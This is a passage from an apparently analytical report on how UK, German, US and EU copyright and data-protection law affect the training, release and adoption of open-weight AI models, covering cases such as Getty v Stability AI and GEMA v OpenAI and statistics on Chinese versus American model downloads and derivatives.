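The duty also does not fall on a German company that only uses the finished model. The recital could indirectly affect the choice of base model if a foreign developer withheld its weights because it decided the EU market was not worth the trouble. But the recital gives an engineer choosing between two available models very little reason to prefer one.

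### Getty Images v Stability AI

British law has an older remedy for copying done abroad. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a business infringes if it imports, possesses or distributes "an article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Under section 27(3), an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. A book printed legally in a country where its copyright had expired can therefore be an infringing copy when it enters the UK.

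Getty Images, a photograph agency, tried to apply this rule to an AI model when it sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. It alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its photographs, and its main claim was originally that the training itself infringed copyright. Getty abandoned that claim shortly before closing submissions, after accepting that it had no evidence of any training in the UK. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) stresses that this alone was enough to end the claim, even though Stability is a UK company and had developers there. Getty also dropped its claim about infringing output, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples.

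TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes an irony in UK law. The UK's narrow mining exception gives copyright owners more protection on paper than most countries do, but it also keeps training out of the country, so owners lose the chance to sue over training there.

The import claim survived. Getty argued that Stability's finished model was an infringing copy because training it had required copying Getty's photographs, and that copying would have infringed copyright if done in the UK. Getty made an important concession by not claiming that the weights contained copies of the photographs, and it had no evidence that the model had memorised any.

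The High Court rejected this on 4 November 2025 in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith first agreed with Getty about the meaning of "article", which Stability wanted to confine to physical objects. When Parliament passed the Act in 1988, people stored electronic copies on floppy disks and magnetic tape, but she held that courts should read the Act in light of later technology. A file in cloud storage can therefore be an article.

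Getty lost because Smith held that an article cannot be an infringing copy unless it has contained a copy at some point, however briefly. She relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about memory chips that held copied data for a fraction of a second. Each chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a copy of a photograph, so they were not an infringing copy, even though Stability had copied photographs to produce them.

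The expert evidence supports that conclusion for Getty's photographs, though not for every work in the training data. One expert noted that a dataset used in training took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, roughly 64,000 times smaller. The model clearly can't store the whole dataset, but it could store a few images, and experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some training images.

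Smith also made findings of fact in case a higher court disagreed with her on the law, and most of them favour Getty. She found that downloading the weights from Hugging Face counts as importing them, and that people in the UK had done so many times, perhaps millions. Stability was responsible for distributing several versions this way, and it knew or had reason to believe that the training data included protected works scraped without consent. But customers who use Stability's own online service, hosted outside the UK, do not import the model, because they never receive a copy.

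In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. Her ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), describes the meaning of "infringing copy" as a novel point on which reasonable lawyers may differ. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*, Getty argues that she gave too little weight to the wording of section 27(3), which refers to the making of the article. That is a fair point, since the section does concern how the article was made. But it applies to something that the Act calls a copy, and Smith's reading gives that word some effect.

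Stability is challenging the judge's findings that an intangible model can be an article and that a download can be an import. Taylor Wessing (2026) thinks the Court of Appeal may well decide that Parliament meant the rules on direct copying to cover intangible infringements of this kind. Getty would then lose for a different reason. The court heard the appeal on 11 and 12 November 2026 and reserved its decision. It had not published a judgment by 3 December, according to *Getty诉Stability AI版权案二审焦点在模型权重* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site ITBear.

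For now, Rättzén's fifth step holds in the UK. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* reaches the same practical conclusion for models that do not store or reproduce protected works. A win for Getty would change this. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) observes that Getty's argument could have made every generative model trained on unlicensed works infringing once someone downloaded it in the UK. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* mentions injunctions against distribution as well as damages.

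The burden would fall almost entirely on open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights on American servers and sells access to them would import nothing, even if it had trained on the same works. Copyright law would then give British firms a reason to prefer closed services to downloadable models from any country, which was not Getty's aim.

### The Munich rulings on memorised songs

A week after Smith's judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a model that did contain copies. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court found that the model had memorised the lyrics and that their presence in the weights was itself a reproduction, even though the weights are only numbers. It held that the mining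 exception did not cover this, because a lasting copy inside the finished model does not serve the analysis of works. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

The same court later found that a model made by Suno, an American company whose software generates songs, had also memorised protected works. These are first-instance rulings, so other German courts need not follow them.

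The London and Munich courts, often said to have disagreed about whether weights are copies, had very different evidence before them. GEMA picked particular works and showed that the model could reproduce them. Getty offered no such proof for any of its photographs and did not claim that the weights contained them. The type of work also matters. The experts in the Getty case named duplication in the training data as the presumed main cause of memorisation. Song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, while a stock photograph that appears in the data only once or twice has much less influence on the weights.

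On GEMA's facts, Smith's reasoning might have led to liability too. If a file of weights contains a lyric, it is an article that contains a copy, and she had already found that downloading such a file counts as importing it. The two courts would still disagree somewhat about what "contains" means. Smith described Stable Diffusion's weights as purely the product of patterns and features learnt in training, while the Munich court in effect took the same view of memorised text as Cooper and Grimmelmann. The Munich view seems better where a model can reliably reproduce the text, since a compressed file also holds a song only as numbers. No British court has had to decide the point.

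Memorisation lets a country with strict copyright law reach models trained abroad, despite territoriality. If the weights contain a lyric, anyone who downloads them in Germany makes a new copy of the lyric there, wherever the model was trained. Whether the training was lawful doesn't matter either. A model trained on a million articles without permission can safely be distributed in Germany if it has memorised none of them, while a model whose developer fully complied with Japanese law can infringe because it memorised one song. The Munich approach therefore penalises memorisation but does little to apply Germany's training rules abroad.

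### One model in three countries

Suppose the Osaka developer trained its model on a large web scrape, as Japanese law allows. The scrape included news articles whose German and British publishers had refused permission, and hundreds of copies of one pop song's lyrics. The model has memorised the lyrics but none of the articles. The developer posts the weights on Hugging Face, and a furniture retailer's engineers in Hamburg, Leeds and Chicago each download them to run a customer-service chatbot on local servers.

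**Germany.** The publishers have no German copyright claim over the training, because all the copying took place in Japan. The Commission might fine the developer for ignoring their opt-outs, if Recital 106 has the force its drafters intended. The song poses a greater legal risk. On the Munich court's reasoning, the songwriter could sue the developer for offering a file that contains the lyrics, and the retailer for the copy on its Hamburg server. If the chatbot recites the song to a customer, the retailer is the more likely defendant, because it operates the service. The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company* offers some support for this. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that he suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini.

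In the United Kingdom, nobody is liable over the articles as long as Smith's judgment stands. If the Court of Appeal reverses it, the developer could be liable for distributing the weights, and the retailer for importing them and possessing them in the course of business. Each would be liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy. The retailer could plausibly plead ignorance at first, but probably not after a publisher's lawyers had written to it. The public summary of training data that the EU requires might also give it reason to believe this. The song is a risk for both companies even under the current judgment, because the weights arguably do contain a copy of it. The retailer could also be directly liable if its chatbot reproduces the lyrics.

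**United States.** American copyright law does not govern the training in Osaka either. It has an import rule much like section 27(3), which covers copies whose making would have infringed had US law applied. To use it, the publishers would have to show that the weights are a copy of their articles and overcome the argument that the training would have been fair use.

The songwriter has a better claim, since the U.S. Copyright Office's view of memorised text would cover both the developer and the retailer. Both could plead fair use. The retailer could add that a chatbot about sofas does not compete with a pop song, though that argument gets weaker if the chatbot reproduces the song.

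American claimants do sue companies other than the one that trained the model. EVOX Productions has sued Hugging Face and the art website DeviantArt, along with the AI developers Stability and Runway, over about 104,000 of its car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that three of the four defendants asked the court in October 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the training was fair use.

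If the Osaka developer had rented servers in Oregon instead, the publishers could have challenged the training itself in an American court. Getty is suing Stability in the United States in a separate case, and told Press Gazette that it will use the London court's findings of fact.

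## How copyright and data protection law change which open models are trained and released

Copyright law applies to a finished model abroad mainly because of the text the model has memorised. The law may have more influence earlier, when a developer chooses its data and decides where to offer the weights. It may also affect how much the developer is willing to disclose about its sources.

### Pirated books in American and Chinese models

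Training on pirated books is legally risky almost everywhere, so if copyright law deters developers from using any source, it should deter them from using shadow libraries. These include Library Genesis (LibGen), which offers millions of pirated books and papers, and Anna's Archive, which gathers and mirrors the contents of LibGen and similar sites.

Meta first tried to license books for its Llama models, according to Judge Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey* and documents unsealed in that case. Its staff discussed spending up to $100 million, but publishers often did not hold the rights it needed. In 2023, after the question had reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta gave up on licensing and used LibGen, a library of pirated books. One employee had warned colleagues that licensing even a single book would undercut the company's fair-use defence. American law therefore shaped Llama's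 training data partly by giving Meta a reason not to pay for books. Legal risk was also part of why Anthropic, whose models are closed, moved towards using the purchased books at issue in *Bartz*.

DeepSeek is the best-documented Chinese case. *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025) points out that the company's own paper on DeepSeek-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, names Anna's Archive as a source. The DeepSeek-VL paper describes turning roughly a million e-books into page images to teach the model to read documents, but it doesn't disclose what went into DeepSeek's language models. For the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, the company has said only that it used "plain web pages and e-books", as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Alibaba is equally vague about Qwen3. In the description quoted in Stanford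 CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, the company says that its 36-trillion-token corpus includes books but doesn't say where they came from.

Hwang and Levine take this as a sign that Chinese authorities police a model's output more than the sources it was trained on, which fits the country's enforcement record. They are also lobbying for the United States to declare training lawful, so they have a reason to stress how lax China is.

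The most direct evidence of a national difference comes from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. In January 2025 it wrote on its blog that it had given about 30 companies, most of them Chinese, fast access to its collection. It said most American companies had backed away once they understood that the service was illegal. Anna's Archive was campaigning for copyright reform at the time and offered no proof. Its account may well be right about who asked for access, but Meta got the files without asking, by downloading them through BitTorrent, a public file-sharing system.

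### The cost of honouring opt-outs

National laws also differ on how they treat web pages whose owners refuse AI crawlers. DeepSeek mentioned respecting robots.txt in its documentation for an early model, but Stanford CRFM found that the company had not answered a public question about its crawler's name. Site owners need that name to block the crawler specifically.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how much performance a developer loses by leaving these pages out. They define the "data compliance gap" as the difference in performance between two otherwise identical models, one trained on a corpus that respects opt-outs and one trained on a corpus that does not. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages, and removed every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8 per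 cent. The biggest losses came from news, science and health sites.

The researchers then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Averaged over ten general-knowledge benchmarks, the model trained on the full corpus scored 42.5 and the one trained on data that complied with opt-outs scored 42.8. They trained another without any pages from 1,158 news publishers, to simulate the whole industry opting out, and it scored 42.6.

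Both of the main models scored 32.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25. Scores this close to chance leave little room to detect a loss of knowledge, so the tie is weak evidence that the compliant model knows as much as the other. On other tests, the compliant model was worse at facts that come from tables and lists, and at rejecting deliberately falsified claims.

A second experiment used better-trained models. The team took a compliant model already trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the restricted pages from one field. Adding medical pages raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from biomedical papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of public-health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. News pages and pages on mathematics and science made no consistent difference. When the team ran the same comparison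 on models with far less training, accuracy did not rise on PubMedQA and hardly rose on the other test. Opt-outs may therefore reduce accuracy more as training gets longer, though a few runs can't establish that.

The losses are small partly because a newspaper's opt-out does not cover copies of its articles on other websites. The share of documents containing a long passage matching the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent after filtering. Filtering still reduced how much of the newspaper's text the models could repeat, and they answered slightly fewer questions about its articles correctly.

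Fan and colleagues did not study pirated books, so none of this measures their value. In internal messages, Meta staff described LibGen as essential for matching the best models' scores, whereas an expert witness for Meta told the court that any single book changed performance by less than 0.06 per cent. Both can be true, since a collection of millions can matter a great deal even if no single book does. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa and colleagues, 2024) provides some independent support from Norway, comparing models trained with and without protected works. Books and newspapers improved the results overall, but fiction may have made them slightly worse.

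### Apertus and Comma

A few groups have built complete models under strict rules about data. The best known is Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025. Its developers started from existing web collections, which respected only the opt-outs in force when a crawler visited each page. They then removed pages from sites that had since blocked popular AI crawlers (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025, *Apertus*). This removed more English text than text in other languages. Sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, most often.

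The larger pretrained checkpoint did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on the team's general language benchmarks, and a little worse than Alibaba's comparable Qwen2.5. The finished assistant was further behind in mathematics, but companies such as Alibaba put far more work into post-training for mathematics, so the web pages missing from the training data are unlikely to be the main cause.

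*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter experiment, which used only public-domain and openly licensed text. The researchers collected eight terabytes of it, including old books, government documents and code. They then trained two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. These performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of mostly unlicensed text. Comma did well on factual knowledge and code but worse on everyday common sense, possibly because blogs and hobby sites rarely carry an open licence.

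Qwen3's eight-billion-parameter model beats Comma comfortably, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The comparison mixes two effects, because Comma's strict rule limits both the kind and the amount of text a developer can use. EU law is much less strict, so Apertus is a better guide to how much performance a well-funded developer would lose by complying with it. Apertus's results suggest that the loss is modest.

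### Meta's exclusion of European developers

Laws can also influence a developer's decision, after training, about who may have a model's weights. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its forthcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. It blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

When Llama 3.2 came out in September 2024, anyone could use its two small text models. The terms for its vision models, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, granted no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could use products that others had built on them. A furniture retailer in Hamburg could not lawfully use these models to build an assistant that assesses photographs of damaged sofas, but it could buy one from an American company that had. Llama 4, released in April 2025, kept the same exclusion, and because all its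 models were multimodal, European developers had no rights to use any of them.

Meta told reporters that the obstacle to releasing the models in the EU was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, not the AI Act. It had planned to train on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram, but paused in June 2024 at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU. Yet Meta intended to release the same models in the United Kingdom, where data protection law is almost identical, and it was organising an open letter calling for more predictable European rules on AI. It probably excluded the EU at least partly to put pressure on regulators.

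Meta resumed its rollout of AI services in the EU in March 2025, when it launched its assistant there. In May it began training on European adults' public posts, after the Irish regulator had reviewed its safeguards and a court in Cologne had declined to block the training. In September it offered Llama to EU institutions and several European governments as part of a programme for American allies, but the Llama 4 licence still excluded ordinary European developers.

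Tencent, a Chinese technology company, went further by excluding the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from some of its Hunyuan model licences. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker run by researchers in Dublin, now lists EU training summaries filed by both companies for newer models, so neither seems to regard Europe as off limits any longer.

Developers also tighten licences for commercial reasons. In August 2026, Alibaba released a preview of its next Qwen architecture under its own licence, and it wants to charge its largest commercial users, according to The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026). The article suggests that Alibaba may therefore lose the AI Act's exemption for open-source models. The exemption never covered the copyright policy or the training summary, so losing it would only add other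 documentation requirements.

### The GDPR and the Italian order against DeepSeek

The GDPR requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, and pretraining uses such data whenever a scraped page names someone. Developers cannot get consent from millions of strangers, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". To use this basis, a developer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Europe's data protection authorities accepted in December 2024 that AI training can satisfy this test, depending on the facts. Health data, political opinions and other sensitive information need a further justification.

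*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists two more duties. Article 14 requires developers to inform people whose data they obtained from another source, and Article 21 gives those people a right to object. Meta can meet these duties fairly easily for its own users because it can send them a notice with a form. A company that scrapes the open web has no obvious way to contact the people whose data it collects.

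The GDPR is also less tied to territory than copyright. It covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour, wherever the servers are. It is less clear whether the GDPR covers a company that only publishes model weights online and runs no service in Europe.

When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies behind it. The letter, sent on 28 January 2025, asked what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked about training data and how they informed people whose data they had scraped. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

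The order applied to the chatbot, which sent Italians' conversations to DeepSeek, but it did not remove the R1 model's weights from Hugging Face. A company in Milan could still download them and run the model on its own machines without sending data to DeepSeek. It would then have its own duties under the GDPR. The order therefore had almost no effect on the supply of open models, less than headlines about Italy blocking DeepSeek imply.

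The Garante's earlier case against OpenAI did cover training. In March 2023 the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and in April it accepted remedies that included privacy notices and a way to opt out of training. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that the Garante later found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI contested, and an order to run a six-month public information campaign. It did not require OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the model.

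### Why developers stopped naming their sources

A published list of sources can become evidence in court, which has probably made developers more wary of naming theirs. Meta's paper on the first Llama, in February 2023, named Books3, a collection of pirated books, and authors relied on the paper when they sued Meta that July. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published less than two weeks after the suit, mentioned only publicly available sources. In March 2024, authors sued Nvidia and the software company Databricks over open models whose documentation named datasets containing Books3.

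Meta's unsealed messages show a more direct link between secrecy and legal risk. One of the precautions an employee proposed was not to publicly mention any training data, including LibGen.

Broader measures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The decline in the Foundation Model Transparency Index coincided with the lawsuits, but also with stronger competition, and a company may keep its training data secret to protect a good recipe from rivals as well as to hide pirated books from lawyers. Longpre and colleagues measured a fall in downloads of models with disclosed data, which also has another cause. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads went to small models for classifying or comparing text, many of them from research teams that routinely described their data. Downloads later shifted to larger generative models from companies that disclose less about their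 data.

American law does not require developers to keep their training data secret. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, operates under the same fair-use doctrine as Meta and publishes its training data, data mixtures and intermediate model versions. It had less to hide than Meta, and it has no product to protect from competitors.

Legislators have tried to counter the secrecy by requiring disclosure. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) explains that California's law requires information in 12 categories and also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in November xAI asked a federal appeals court to block enforcement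 against it, after a lower court had refused.

### What open-weight developers have filed in the EU

Companies at first largely ignored the EU's requirement to publish a summary of training content. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes the short passages that OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral included with their models in late 2025, which were far less detailed than the official template. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only four documents presented as summaries, none of them from the largest developers (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

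The number of summaries rose once the European Commission could fine companies. The AI Accountability Lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, found 39 in August 2026 and 80 by early December. It considers another 46 missing. The lab grades each summary using 242 checks that Blankvoort and colleagues designed. The "transparency" grade measures whether the information is clear and complete, and the "usefulness" grade measures whether a rightsholder could find, understand and act on it.

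| Region | Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Europe | Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Europe | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| United States | Nvidia, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| United States | Google, Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| United States | Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |
| United States | OpenAI, GPT-OSS | Missing | Missing |
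| China | MiniMax M3 | C+ | C |
| China | Tencent, Hy3 | C+ | C |
| China | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| China | Alibaba, Qwen | None listed | None listed |
| China | Moonshot, Kimi | None listed | None listed |

The kind of developer explains more of the difference in grades than region does. The European developers with the top grades have made openness their main selling point, while Mistral, a large commercial developer, scores about the same as Google, MiniMax and Tencent. In its document for Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

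The lack of a known training-data summary from Alibaba matters most to downstream developers because so many of them use Qwen. Alibaba's models appear neither among the summaries found nor on the preliminary list of missing ones. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) named Alibaba among several Chinese companies that had recently released models but whose summaries the lab could not find. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen/Wan*, a general statement on training data, lists public internet content, data from partners and contractors, and synthetic data, but names no dataset or website. Alibaba last updated it on 4 January 2026, three days after California's law took effect, so the company may have been responding more to that law than to the EU's.

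DeepSeek now files a summary of its training data, but the summary has not made the corpus much clearer to people who work with the model. NVIDIA's page for a version of DeepSeek-V4, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, gives the size of the training text as more than ten trillion tokens and lists DeepSeek's collection method as "Undisclosed".

Even the better commercial summaries omit the details a copyright owner would most want. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody can check which pages were in it. No summary listed any of the sources at issue in the current lawsuits. Companies may be avoiding self-incrimination, though some may not have used those sources for the models in question.

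The Commission may eventually demand more from providers. Its AI Office sent them their first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If it did so because a provider had not published a training-data summary, the disclosure rule would start to determine which open models European firms can lawfully obtain.

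### Ranking the evidence

The evidence is strongest for the law's effect on release. Meta excluded Europeans in the licence terms for its multimodal models and named the GDPR as the reason, so linking the exclusion to the law takes little inference, even if Meta also wanted to make a political point. But the case concerns privacy law rather than copyright, and it is hard to generalise from one company's multimodal models to all open models.

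Disclosure comes second. The number of EU summaries rose from four to 80 in the year enforcement began, which would be hard to explain without the law. Lawsuits plausibly also make developers more secretive, but the evidence for this relies heavily on Meta's messages. Neither finding shows that a developer cancelled a model or made a worse one.

The evidence that the law changes open models is weakest for training data. Meta and DeepSeek both used shadow libraries under very different laws, and the clearest examples of restraint come from research groups that limited their data to make a point. Results from small models suggest that honouring web opt-outs would not have made a general-purpose model much worse in 2025. Books may matter considerably more than the opted-out web data, but few companies would now admit to having the library needed to test this properly, and the test would also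 require a commercial-scale training run.

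## Which base models developers build on

Copyright and privacy law can influence downstream products only through the base models that developers choose. No register records those choices, so researchers rely on the traces developers leave, and the furniture retailer's engineer leaves very few. Hugging Face counts her download of Qwen3, perhaps several times if her servers fetch the weights again at each restart. It counts her fine-tuned version as a Qwen derivative only if she uploads it and names its parent, which a retailer has no reason to do. She runs the model on the company's own machines, so no hosting service logs its output, and she won't publish a scientific paper or a press release about it.

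The evidence other developers leave of which base models they use shows a shift towards Chinese models since 2024. The size of the shift, and which developers have made it, vary a good deal depending on the evidence used.

### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face and assigned each to China, the United States or Europe based on its developer's headquarters. Between November 2023 and March 2026, Chinese models were downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025.

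Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese total, mostly from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had about as many downloads as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined.

A download here means any request for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. Automatic software tests inflate the counts by repeatedly fetching small models. Longpre and colleagues cite the tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, which keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. Other errors make the counts too low. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers counts once, and downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform, do not count.

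Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from August onwards. China's lead grew from 23 million to 428 million downloads during those unfiltered months, so automated traffic may account for some of the growth. However, Lambert and Brand find the same trend in other measures of use.

Longpre and colleagues cleaned their data more strictly. They counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. They also ignored downloads of anything more than a year old, to exclude obsolete models that software keeps fetching. For the year to August 2025 they put China at 17.1 per cent of downloads and the United States at 15.8 per cent. Both shares are low because the study covers 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators and text classifiers, and because more than half of the downloads went to models from individual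 users and online groups with no national base. If a volunteer repackages Qwen, downloads of that copy count towards the volunteer. China had 52 per cent of the downloads that went to Chinese or American developers.

The strict count also puts DeepSeek ahead of Qwen, the other main Chinese developer, by 9.6 per cent to 4.6, whereas Lambert and Brand find Qwen far ahead. Removing repeated requests probably explains much of the difference, because repeats inflate the counts for small models most and Qwen has the most popular small models.

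In its spring report on open models, Hugging Face (2026) attributed 41 per cent of the past year's downloads to Chinese models. The American share in the same data was 36.5 per cent, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*.

*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Hugging Face counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads since the start of the year, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The Qwen figure is more than double Lambert and Brand's total for over two years. Use was growing fast, with 154 million downloads in February alone, and Hugging Face probably also includes types of model that Lambert and Brand leave out, such as those that index text for search.

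Alibaba's own figure is higher still, at over three billion. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* traces it to a statement the company emailed to journalists. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), which reprints a China Daily article, the figure is a cumulative total that includes ModelScope and other platforms. But Rai describes it as the total for the past six months, and nobody outside Alibaba can check either account.

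### Derivatives

Many people who download a model only want to run it, so derivatives are better evidence than downloads of what developers build on. Someone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can name its parent in a tag. Lambert and Brand used these tags to count the new derivatives of the models they tracked each month. They included only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded copies that only convert a model to another file format for use on personal computers.

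By this measure, China's share of new derivatives rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. Europe's fell from a peak of 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent.

These regional shares are mostly the shares of single companies. Mistral's early models produced Europe's peak. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for almost all of China's share, having risen from 1 per cent of new derivatives in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and has since fallen to 11 per cent. Because this evidence largely compares three companies, it is harder to attribute the shift to national factors, including law.

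February 2026 was probably also a good month for Qwen, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand say Qwen's share has usually been 40 per cent or more since May 2025.

Hugging Face's August report counted all existing derivatives rather than each month's additions. It found 151,448 based on Qwen, with 180 to 210 more appearing every day, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes. Google's models had 82,506 and Meta's about 58,000. Qwen has just over half of the three companies' combined total, a clear lead but a much smaller one than a 69 per cent share would be. The total includes derivatives made when Llama was the usual choice, and Google's figure probably includes derivatives of older models that are not chatbots.

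The total also depends on what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models, or over 200,000 including every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Lambert and Brand exclude such files. Hugging Face appears to include them, and they would make up almost a fifth of its Qwen total.

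Parentage tags also have errors. Uploaders fill them in voluntarily, and many name only the immediate parent. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Alibaba and Google, is Unsloth, an account that republishes other developers' models in forms that are easier to fine-tune. A developer who starts from Unsloth's copy of Qwen may name Unsloth as the parent, and Lambert and Brand's method would then miss the link to Alibaba. Spam also distorted their figures for June 2024.

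Derivative share also counts every upload equally, even those few people use. The AI Wire reports that 85.6 per cent of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Derivative share is therefore a reasonable guide to what people experiment with, but it doesn't reliably show what ends up in widely used products.

### Tokens served through OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to the hosted model they choose and records how many tokens each model processes. Lambert and Brand obtained its figures for the ten most-used open models each month. Chinese models' share rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026.

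Token shares on OpenRouter are volatile. DeepSeek had up to 75.6 per cent of the tokens in June 2025 and 31.1 per cent by January. The phone maker Xiaomi went from nothing to 27.2 per cent within weeks of releasing a single model in December. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter data but decided against it, because the service has a limited set of users and attracts requests for models that are hard to reach elsewhere. Using a hosted model is also different from building a derivative. Still, software tests rarely need to generate this much text, so automated downloads probably don't fully explain the shift towards Chinese models.

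Depending on the measure, then, the Chinese share is anywhere from 17 to 73 per cent:

| What the measure counts | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |
| Downloads on Hugging Face (Hugging Face) | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Deduplicated downloads of recent models of all kinds (Longpre and colleagues) | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
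| New derivatives of tracked models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Tokens from the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 72.7% | At most 27.3% |

### Model choice in scientific papers

These figures all classify models by where their developers are and don't show where the users are. Scientific papers give some idea of where users are, because authors list their institutions. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left about 157,000 papers that used a model, from January 2023 to June 2026.

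About 63,000 of the papers used only one family of models. These are the most informative because they reflect a choice, whereas a paper that compares many models will include most of the famous ones anyway. In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 22.0 per cent of single-family papers, Llama in 8.6 per cent and Mistral in 0.8 per cent. OpenAI's closed GPT models were still the most common at 44.2 per cent, down from 80.9 per cent in 2023.

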